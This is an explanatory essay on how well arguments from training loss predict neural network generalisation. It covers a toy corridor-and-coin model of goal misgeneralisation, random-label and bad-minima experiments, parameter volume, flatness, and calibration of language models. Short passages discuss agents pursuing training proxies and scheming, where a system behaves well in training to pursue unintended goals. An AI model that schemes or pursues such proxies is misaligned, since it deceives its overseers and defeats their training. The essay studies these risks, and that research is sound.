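# How well arguments from loss minimisation predict the way neural networks generalise

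## What loss minimisation fixes and what it leaves open

Arguments from loss minimisation predict what a trained AI system will do from what would have scored best in training. Developers train a chatbot or a game-playing program by choosing a number that measures how badly it does on a large set of examples and having a computer reduce that number, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. On this argument, if giving honest probabilities would score best in training, we would expect the system to give honest probabilities, and if chasing reward would score best, we would expect it to chase reward. Much writing about future AI, both hopeful and gloomy, relies on this kind of inference.

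### Networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians. The function is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a few more weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing negatives with zero, to every resulting number. With the weights fixed, the network computes one function from inputs (such as pixels or text) to outputs (such as a label, or a probability for each possible next word). Changing the weights generally changes that function.

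The training loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples. Training usually lowers it by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L the loss, ∇L the list of slopes and η the step size. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights and does not compare whole networks.

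Language models are trained in several stages, each of which minimises or maximises some quantity. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well, and typically uses the same loss.

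In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the network's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely, without giving the network correct answers to copy. The negative of the average reward can serve as the loss, so the same arguments apply, with the complication that the training examples now depend on what the network does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the training stages for frontier systems as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning against rewards that a program can verify. Developers use some of these stages deliberately to shape the values a system will act on.

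### Two kinds of new input

In-distribution generalisation means doing well on new examples from the training distribution, the source of the training examples. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on kinds of input that the training data did not contain. If a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs from one website, other photographs from that site test in-distribution generalisation, and charcoal sketches test out-of-distribution generalisation.

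The difference is large in practice because a developer can measure in-distribution performance by holding back some of the examples and testing on them later, but that test doesn't measure performance on the sketches. Two networks can reach the same answers on every photograph through different internal processes, and Levine points out that testing on held-back photographs cannot distinguish between those processes.

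Logic alone doesn't determine how a network generalises either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the observation that deduction forces no relationship between data already seen and data not yet seen. Generalising therefore also requires an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method favour one low-loss solution over another. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes an older definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used "bias" to mean any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency alone would never be enough to choose between them.

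### The argument in steps

A loss argument infers from "this behaviour gives low loss in training" to "the trained network will behave this way on new inputs". Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects for low loss.
2. Behaviour B gives the lowest loss, or most of the networks with low loss have B.
3. Training reaches such a network.
4. So the trained network will show B on new inputs.

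Premise 1 is close to true by construction. The problem is in premise 2, which uses "behaviour" in two senses. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so "B gives the lowest loss" can only be a claim about those examples, while the conclusion is about other inputs. If two networks agree on every training example but differ on other inputs, they have the same loss, and minimising it does not rank one above the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes this problem for goals as "goal-environment ambiguity", where two goals that an observer cannot tell apart in training may still produce different behaviour outside it.

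The versions of the argument that people defend all try to close this gap. Some use the fact that cross-entropy has exactly one best set of probabilities for each context, so premise 2 no longer requires a choice between rival solutions, at least in contexts that the training distribution covers. Others strengthen premise 3 by claiming that training reaches a simple network among the low-loss ones, and that B is simple. Counting arguments rely on the "most" in premise 2. They claim that far more low-loss networks have B than lack it, and they also need training to act roughly like a random draw. The relevant measure for such a draw is parameter volume, the share of possible weight settings that produce a given behaviour, and counting the behaviours one can imagine is a poor way to estimate it. Arguments about reward replace low loss with reward in premise 1 and take B to be something like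 "do whatever scores well", which has a definite meaning even on inputs that never appeared in training.

### A corridor with a coin

What loss minimisation leaves open is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. This one comes from the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, and a version with only two weights is enough here.

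An agent stands in a corridor with a coin either to its right or to its left. It receives two numbers. One is a, a positive constant that carries no information about the coin. The other is b·s, where b is a positive constant and s is +1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left. The agent's policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) computes

score = w1·a + w2·b·s

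and moves right if the score is positive, left if it is negative. The intended rule, "go to the coin", has w1 = 0 and w2 positive. The rule "move right" has w1 positive and w2 = 0. It is a proxy, meaning a rule that matches the intended one on the training data and departs from it elsewhere.

In training the coin is always on the right, so the only input is (a, b) and the correct action is always "right". The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), approaches zero as the score grows. Any weights with w1·a + w2·b above zero act correctly in every training episode, and scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The proxy, the intended rule and infinitely many mixtures of the two can all reach near-zero loss this way.

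Gradient descent starting from zero adds a positive multiple of (a, b) to the weights at each step, so after any number of steps the weights are c·(a, b) for some positive c. The score is then c(a² + b²) with the coin on the right and c(a² − b²) with the coin on the left. So when the coin is on the left, the agent walks away from it if a is larger than b, and goes to it if b is larger.

If one agent has a = 2 and b = 1 and another has these values swapped, one agent's coin-left score is 3c and the other's is −3c, so they do opposite things. But the growth of c depends only on a² + b², which is 5 for both, so their losses are the same at every training step. The difference in behaviour comes from how the input is encoded.

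Starting from different weights changes little in the long run. The starting weights add a fixed amount to the coin-left score while c keeps growing, so the encoding, rather than the initialisation, eventually determines how linear policies like this one generalise, as Levine notes. This can take a very large number of steps, though, because c grows only with the logarithm of that number.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result for linear classifiers on data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough step size and from any starting point, turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The loss contains no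 term for margin or length, so the preference comes from the algorithm. Late in training, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so only the examples nearest the boundary still move the weights, and the weights end up as a sum of those examples. When (a, b) is the only example, the weights therefore end up pointing along (a, b).

Next, put the coin on the left in a few training episodes. The input there is (a, −b) and the correct action is "left", so the maximum-margin solution has to meet two conditions:

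w1·a + w2·b ≥ 1 and −w1·a + w2·b ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives w2·b ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both is w1 = 0, w2 = 1/b, so the agent follows the coin no matter how much larger a is than b. The share of coin-left episodes does not affect this limit.

The share of episodes with the coin on the left strongly affects how soon the agent learns to follow the coin. If that share is one in a hundred, w1·a settles at about 2.3 (half the logarithm of 99) while w2·b grows without bound, and the agent turns left for the coin only once w2·b exceeds w1·a. "w1 = 0" therefore means that w1 becomes negligible relative to w2, not that it reaches zero. Before w2·b overtakes w1·a, a pure "move right" policy can reduce the average loss from 0.69 at the start to about 0.056 while getting every coin-left episode wrong, so training looks nearly finished on a loss curve. Soudry and colleagues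 found that the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of about 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t.

The extra episodes add corridors with the coin on the left to the training distribution, where the two rules produce different losses. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the same repair in a game with apples, shields and monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting too many shields in longer games, after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. This repair requires someone to think of the missing situation first.

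The loss leaves open the choice of optimiser as well as the encoding. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result applies to plain gradient descent, and that Adam, a popular variant which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its slope, has a different bias. In the corridor, the two methods can produce different behaviour from the same data and loss function. Suppose the constant signal is replaced by four constant signals of size 1, and the coin signal has size 3. Gradient descent from zero gives a coin-left score proportional to 4 × 1² − 3² = −5, so the agent goes to the coin. Under Adam, all five weights grow at the same rate (apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant in the method), so the coin-left score is proportional to 4 × 1 − 3 = 1 and the agent walks right.

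It is less clear how much of this holds in real networks. According to *Position* (2026), theorists have extended the maximum-margin result to a class of deep networks, and experiments on small image datasets show that margins keep growing after the training error reaches zero. But a deep network builds internal features, so nobody can read a and b off the input. Levine lists the corridor as an open problem for two-layer networks with as few as two hidden units, even when the coin never appears on the left.

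Image classifiers show at least a recognisable counterpart to a and b. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how readily a network picks it up. On pictures of birds against various backgrounds, the classifiers relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and changing the background's availability changed how much they relied on it.

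### Predicting and explaining

Suppose someone had trained the corridor agent without doing the algebra, then tested it with a coin on the left. Whether the agent walked away from the coin or went to it, they could explain the result by loss minimisation, because moving right and going to the coin both gave a low loss in training. Since this explanation fits either result, it doesn't predict which one will happen. The algebra does better because it gives the sign of a² − b² before training, and an experiment could have proved it wrong.

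The same two questions apply to any argument from loss minimisation. The first is whether someone stated the claim before the experiment (an advance prediction) or explained the result afterwards. The second is which premises the argument needs besides low loss. In the corridor case, the prediction was made in advance, and it also depends on the scales of the inputs and the bias of the optimiser.

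Outside such toy cases, Levine says, researchers observe which extrapolation gradient descent selects only after training, and do not yet predict it. Brown and Young have started to make such predictions. They trained nearly 300 small maze agents to seek coloured shapes, and built a model with a few parameters that predicts from an agent's training history which of two objects it will go for. The model also works for kinds of training history it was not fitted to. Its extra premise is a measure of how similar the features are to one another, which they had to estimate from agents they had already trained.

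There is less basis for the most worrying predictions. One of these is scheming, in which a system behaves well in training as a means to goals its developers did not intend. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged that the earlier discussions of scheming it listed had proceeded "without strong theoretical underpinnings". It asked for theories that connect the inductive biases of gradient descent with the conditions that scheming would require.

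## Why networks with low training loss usually do well on similar data

In the simplest loss argument, behaviour B is "answers correctly" and the new inputs are fresh examples from the training distribution. For example, a network with low loss on 50,000 labelled photographs should also label the next photograph from the same collection correctly. This prediction is usually correct, but low training loss alone doesn't determine the network's answers on other inputs, so the argument needs another premise. The oldest candidate was a premise about the network's size.

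### Random labels and the number of weights

A model with far fewer weights than training examples can't fit arbitrary labels, so if it fits the real ones, it has probably found a pattern. A model with more weights than examples can memorise each one, so on the traditional view we would expect it to overfit, doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image classifiers can fit random labels. They replaced the label of every training image with one picked at random and trained the networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, several architectures reached zero training error. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, Inception v3 matched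 the random labels on 95.20% of training images but classified only 0.11% of test images correctly, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

No predictor could beat chance on randomly labelled test images, so the network could not have succeeded there. But the experiment does rule out the idea that networks generalise because they can't memorise. With the true labels, and without regularisation (techniques that push training towards simpler solutions), the same network reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on the test images. Adding three such techniques (a penalty on large weights, altered copies of the images, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training) raised test accuracy to 77.84%. So regularisation helps, but the network reached most of that accuracy without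 it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n inputs, where each input is a list of d numbers. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a small network by current standards.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared a neural network and a linear model with similar numbers of weights on CIFAR-10. The neural network was a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights. The linear model had 298,369 weights and used pixel intensities and products of pairs of pixels as inputs. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the neural network got 92% of the test images right and the linear model 49%. Counting weights would suggest that both should do about equally poorly. The linear model did overfit, though it stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing, while the neural network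 mostly didn't. Theorists had made a definite prediction before the experiments, and it was wrong about neural networks, the models that matter most. Writers on scheming have since used the episode as an analogy.

### Networks that fit the training data and fail anyway

Perhaps bad solutions hardly exist, in which case low training loss would nearly be enough on its own. Huang and colleagues went looking for them. They took a second set of images from the same source as the training data and minimised

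(1 − β) × (average of −log p on the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on the second set),

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second falls as the network becomes confident that correct labels are wrong. A large enough network can bring both close to zero, and it then has an excellent training loss and poor accuracy on everything else.

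On a toy problem with two classes arranged in a spiral, the resulting networks classified the training points almost perfectly but got less than 53% of test points right, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave 98.5% test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, two copies of a ResNet-18 with the same starting weights both reached 100% training accuracy, but the one with ordinary training got 97.1% of the test images right and the other got 28.2%. On the spiral, Huang and colleagues could also find a bad solution near any of the points they had saved during a normal training run.

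Networks can also reach poor solutions with the ordinary loss, which matters because one might object that nobody trains on this poisoned loss by accident. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* by changing only the starting point. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.) They first trained a network on several damaged copies of each image with random labels until it had memorised them, then continued with the original images and true labels. This second stage still reached 100% training accuracy, but for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 84.8% to 56.0%, which is still far above chance.

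The distances the weights travelled suggest why. Plain SGD moved the weights by about 0.9 in relative terms before it fitted the true labels from an ordinary random start, but by only about 0.2 from the bad start. That small change was enough to fit the labels, and most of the earlier memorisation apparently stayed.

Liu and colleagues then tried three common additions to plain SGD: altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next one. These are the test accuracies for the same network:

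| Training on the true labels | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With altered copies | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

So the plain argument needs at least a premise about where training starts or about regularisation. This is in slight tension with the ImageNet results, where regularisation seemed helpful but not essential. The two are consistent if a random start is already a good one, and regularisation becomes essential only when the start is bad.

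### Drawing weights at random

A popular explanation for why a random start would be good is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weight settings than bad ones do. This is easiest to see with a crude training method that draws all the weights at random, from the distribution normally used for starting weights. If the network gets any training example wrong, the method discards it and draws again, until it finds one that gets every example right.

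This method draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training set S. It doesn't follow gradients or take steps through weight space, so the outcome depends only on the parameter volume of each function. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, and P(S) the total probability of all functions that fit S. The method then returns each function that fits with probability P(f)/P(S), and never returns one that doesn't. Discarding the functions that don't fit leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

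Suppose a network must classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and we describe each function by its answers on 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible sets of answers, and a large network can produce any of them while still getting a perfect training score. More than half of these sets have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. If every set were equally likely, we would therefore expect the network to do no better than guessing on the test images. For the random draw to give good results, the accurate functions must take up enough extra parameter volume to make up for how rare they are.

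Levine notes that if the later layers of a network ignore one of its units, the weights that feed into that unit can take any values without changing the output. A function that needs few units therefore leaves many weights free, so it takes up far more of the space of possible weights than a function that needs every weight at a precise value. This is a reason to expect some preference for simple functions. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021), 2018 work by Valle-Pérez and co-workers found that randomly drawn networks are exponentially biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The exact distribution of the random weights made little difference.

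This account therefore relies partly on a preference for simple functions. That preference helps only if the true labels follow a fairly simple rule, so the account also assumes that they do.

### Random draws compared with gradient descent

In practice, people train networks with gradient descent rather than by drawing weights at random, so the account also depends on both methods finding roughly the same functions. The most direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data, then compare it with one trained by gradient descent, but the number of draws needed grows very quickly with the number of examples. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no example right, fitting ten examples would take about a thousand draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. Real networks have better odds than that on natural labels, but not by enough to make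 the test feasible on large tasks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) cites two such experiments on small versions of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. In both, randomly drawn weights that fitted the data generalised about as well as weights from gradient descent.

Mingard and colleagues got further by not actually drawing random weights. The outputs of very wide networks with random weights approximately follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that statisticians have methods for sampling. They used this to estimate how often the random method would produce each function. For comparison, they trained real networks up to a million times from different random starting weights, stopped each run once the network classified all the training examples correctly, and recorded its answers on a small test set.

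Their main example was the odd-or-even task, with 10,000 training digits, 100 test digits and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Both methods put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions, out of roughly 10^30 possible ones. The two probabilities for each of those functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. In total, 913 functions appeared in both samples, and these covered 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. Agreement was broadly similar on pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, and with several other optimisers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the preference for good functions mostly exists before training starts, and that SGD isn't its main source.

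This is probably the best evidence for the volume account, but it is fairly limited. The tasks have two classes and the test sets at most 100 examples. The estimates for randomly sampled networks rely on an approximation for wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wenzel and others that found larger differences using a different approximation for networks of finite width. A million runs also can't show much about behaviours that occur less than once in a million runs. Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for functions with many errors. All the networks started from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned language model starts from weights produced by long earlier training.

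The optimiser also affected the results even in these experiments. Mingard and colleagues found that an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of the results of ordinary SGD. Batch size also shifted the probabilities, though a change in step size could compensate for that. Neither the optimisers nor the random draws were consistently more accurate. The random draws were slightly more accurate than SGD on the digits, but the optimiser Adam had a lower error than the random draws on the radar data (4.59% against 5.41%).

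Huang and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, 11 gradient-based and two that were not, and all the resulting networks generalised far better than the linear model. Because this held across so many optimisers, the tendency to generalise well presumably has a source other than the optimiser, although the choice of optimiser may still make some difference.

In the corridor with the coin, we can calculate how much random sampling and gradient descent differ. We draw the two weights from a bell curve around zero with the same spread in every direction, and keep the draws that produce a move to the right when the coin is on the right. The fraction of these that produce a move towards a coin on the left is the angle between (a, b) and (a, −b), divided by 180°. With a = 2 and b = 1, the angle is 53°, so 30% produce a move towards the coin and 70% a move away from it.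 With a = 1 and b = 2, the percentages are reversed. In both cases, gradient descent from zero always produces the behaviour that 70% of the kept draws produce.

Adam can even produce the less common behaviour among the random draws. In the version with five signals, where the network trained with gradient descent went to the coin and the one trained with Adam walked right, about 63% of the random draws go to a coin on the left. A coin on the left is a new kind of input here, so this doesn't contradict the results on digits, but it means that agreement between volume and optimiser needs checking case by case.

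### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For larger networks even the Gaussian-process comparison becomes impractical, so researchers have tried to measure volume locally. Huang and colleagues moved away from a trained network in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r in each at which the loss rose above 0.1. In n dimensions the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^n. For the house numbers, the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the poisoned ones.

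That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because a modest difference in width becomes a huge difference in volume when a network has many weights. In a network with 269,722 weights, a region 10% wider in every direction has a volume about 11,000 orders of magnitude larger, because 1.1 is multiplied by itself 269,722 times. The same arithmetic makes the measurement fragile. The average of r^n depends almost entirely on the longest distance found, so one unusually long distance can make a small region look huge. Measuring along straight lines also misses parts of the region that lie around a corner. And in many networks one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the function, so the true volume is often infinite. Fan and colleagues report that Scherlis and Belrose reduce these problems by sampling the directions more cleverly and by weighting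 the volume with the probability density of the starting weights, which keeps it finite.

The volume of such regions might explain why networks don't generalise worse. Fan and colleagues measured it to investigate why networks don't generalise better. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images also fits a subset of 600 of them, and it is much more accurate on the test set than a network trained on those 600 alone. Yet training on the 600 never produces the better network. When they measured the regions using the loss on the small set, the better network's region was much smaller. As they added correctly labelled data, nearly all the regions shrank, but those of the poor solutions shrank faster, until the regions of the better solutions were relatively large.

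So volume seems to predict which solution training finds, but the solution with the most volume can still generalise badly, as it does when there is little data. There were also exceptions on the spiral and on modular arithmetic (a standard task for studying grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data). On these tasks, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the ones from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind could add up to a large total. They may well be right, but then measuring a single small region can't refute the claim that volume predicts which solution training finds, because that region could be one of many.

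### What flatness does and does not indicate

A wide region is also flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Many papers treat flatness as a sign of good generalisation. Huang and colleagues explain the link through the boundary a classifier draws between classes. A small change to the weights moves this boundary slightly. If the boundary is far from the training points, their predicted labels stay the same and the loss stays low. If it tightly encloses individual points, small movements will misclassify them.

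Huang and colleagues used this idea to design a task that should be hard for networks. One class of dots lay inside a circular gap and the other lay outside it. When the gap was wide, the networks learned a circular boundary. When the gap was narrowed, so that any circle separating the classes would run very close to dots of both, the networks learned irregular boundaries instead of the obvious circle. This result is closer to an advance prediction than most of the evidence about flatness is.

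Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, got a different result on a similar task. They trained 100 networks at each of ten gap widths between two circles of points. Every network classified the test points perfectly, although the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. So a sharp solution can be correct if the true boundary runs close to the data, and whether networks learn it must depend on details of the task or the training.

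The departure was larger on real images. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain training gave the flattest solutions and the worst test accuracy, 72.0%. Combining altered copies of the images with SAM, a method designed to find flat solutions, raised accuracy to 90.8%. It also made both of the sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling layers more than 100 times larger. A weight penalty alone made the solutions sharper without improving accuracy. On a harder dataset, TinyImageNet, SAM alone made the solutions slightly flatter and more accurate.

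Some of that gap may come from how closely each network fitted its data. Their reported accuracies imply that plain training reached about 100% on the training images and the regularised version about 98%. Cross-entropy flattens out as the network's probabilities for the correct labels approach 1, so a network with a training loss nearer zero will tend to look flatter for that reason alone. Altered copies also act much like extra data, which Fan and colleagues found shrinks the regions around solutions. The safest reading is that flatness gives some evidence about generalisation when the data and the training method are the same, but rather little when they differ.

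### The learning coefficient

We can describe the volume of low-loss settings more exactly by how quickly it shrinks as we require a lower loss. If a model has a single weight w between −1 and 1 and loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. With two weights and loss a² + b², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε. Each weight that contributes its own squared term to the loss adds 1/2 to the exponent of ε.

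Now take two weights between −1 and 1 with loss a²b². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. The settings with loss at most ε are those where |ab| ≤ √ε, and they cover an area of

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

For ε = 0.0001, the area is about 0.22 for the cross and 0.0003 for the disc. The cross's area is about 700 times larger, even though both cases have two weights.

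For smooth enough models, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1) as ε approaches 0. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a low λ means that many settings are nearly perfect. With m = 1, λ is 1/2 for the loss w² and 1 for a² + b². For a²b², λ is 1/2 and m is 2, which adds a logarithmic factor. An ordinary model with d weights and one best setting has λ = d/2, but λ is often much lower in models where many settings compute the same function.

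A theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe connects λ to performance on fresh data. Suppose the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and predictions average over all weight settings in proportion to how plausible the data make them (Bayesian learning). Then with n examples, the expected extra loss on fresh data is approximately λ/n once n is large. If we use d/2 as the value of λ for the ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, we get an extra loss of 2.7, but guessing evenly among the ten classes has a total loss of only 2.3. The formula isn't meant for so few examples per weight, but the result shows how badly a count of weights can mislead, and using the actual λ instead of d/2 corrects this.

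Watanabe's theorem also gives a precise meaning to the preference for simple solutions. Among settings that fit the truth equally well, the Bayesian average puts increasing weight near those with the lowest local λ as the data grow. Levine stresses that the proof covers only Bayesian learning, and lists extending it to gradient descent as a central open question. Researchers can estimate a network's local λ by running gradient descent with added noise near its trained settings, but the estimate doesn't explain why training reached that solution.

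### Short descriptions

One more route to a guarantee avoids volume and the optimiser altogether, and it needs only a few lines. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of the training distribution. The chance that it gets n independent training examples all right is (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). Now fix some coding scheme for classifiers before looking at the data. At most 2^K classifiers have a description of K bits, so the chance that any of them is that bad and still fits everything is at most 2^K × exp(−en). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with a K-bit description that fits all the training data has a true error of at most

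(K × log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n.

The premise is now that the trained network has a short description. The way training found the network doesn't matter, and neither does the number of weights in itself.

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, writing out every weight at 32 bits takes about 8.6 million bits, which gives a bound of 120 on the error. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever happens. To guarantee an error below 20% with 99% confidence, we would need a description of about 14,400 bits. Flatness helps a little, because we can round the weights of a flat solution without harm, but cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8 only lowers the bound to 30. Huang and colleagues point to a 2017 result by Dziugaite and Roy, who used a related theory to obtain meaningful guarantees for flat solutions.

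Even when the bound is vacuous, it handles random labels correctly, unlike a count of weights. Anyone with the images and a network that memorised their random labels can recover those labels by running the network on the images. Ten-way random labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information, so the network's description can't be much shorter than that, and the bound can never give a useful guarantee for it. The same architecture trained on true labels may have a far shorter description, depending on the data and the solution training found.

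Language models are a different case because they can train on so much text that each passage comes up only once. Training computes the loss on each passage before updating the weights on it, so this loss measures performance on new text. The running training loss is therefore close to the test loss, whatever the size of the network. The two match less closely when the text contains duplicates or training repeats the data, because the network can then lower its loss on a passage by memorising it.

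## What the best possible predictor would do, and whether language models do it

Arguments from loss minimisation should work best for language models. Their training loss is usually close to their loss on new text of the same kind, and a single prediction minimises that loss in each context. We can therefore work out what the best possible predictor would do and check whether real models, which predict less well, do the same.

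### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

Suppose token y follows a certain context with true probability p(y), and the model assigns it q(y). The expected cross-entropy in that context is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and doesn't depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. For any positive z, log z is at most z − 1. Setting z = q(y)/p(y) shows that the divergence is at least Σ p(y) − Σ q(y), where both sums run over the tokens that can occur. The first sum is 1 and the second is at most 1, so the difference is at least zero. The divergence is zero only when q matches p for every token. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and a model reaches it only by predicting the true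 probabilities.

If "yes" follows a question 70% of the time and "no" 30%, a model that assigns 70% to "yes" has an expected loss of 0.611. The expected loss rises to 0.693 if the model assigns 50% and to 0.765 if it assigns 90%, so in this case overconfidence is worse than treating the two answers as equally likely.

Training averages this divergence over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs. The derivation therefore doesn't determine the model's predictions in contexts that never occur, and in practice it constrains them only weakly in rare ones. If the divergence is 1 in a context that makes up a millionth of the text, reducing it to zero lowers the average loss by 0.000001. The true probabilities also describe which text comes next, whether or not that text is accurate. If 70% of the passages that raise a question repeat the same misconception, the best predictor gives that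 misconception a probability of 70%.

Some models can't reach the minimum loss however long they train. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time. Modern language models use far more context, but they don't reach the minimum either, so it is more useful to ask which properties of the best predictor a worse one would share.

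### Calibration

One property of the best possible predictor is calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. But a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated. Because calibration requires much less than perfect prediction, a model might have it long before its loss gets near the minimum.

Minimising cross-entropy does not always produce calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Two equally common classes lie along a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 1/2 at −1 and from 1/2 to 1 at 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve or, with zero slope, a constant. Predicting 1/2 everywhere would be perfectly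 calibrated, but an S-curve has a lower loss, so minimising the loss produces a miscalibrated model.

Logistic regression lacks a way to correct its own output. Suppose a predictor is right only 60% of the time when it assigns 70%. Replacing 70% with 60% in those cases would lower its loss by about 0.023 per case. If it is right 70% of the time, the derivation above shows that any other number would raise the loss. So a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove this, along with an approximate version for smooth relabellings, in which the calibration error and the possible reduction in loss each put an upper bound on the other.

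A deep network could carry out a smooth relabelling of its predictions with a few extra layers. If training finds such easy improvements, the network should end up nearly calibrated even when its loss is far from the minimum. This is an extra assumption about training, which Błasiok and colleagues present as a heuristic. It fits the history fairly well. An earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated, and developers had trained those networks until they fitted small datasets perfectly, so changes that would have improved predictions on new images no longer lowered the training loss. With language models, the training loss stays close to the loss on new text.

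All this concerns single predictions, such as the next token. It is less obvious why a language model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer, since different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to this case in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers per question according to the model's own probabilities and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

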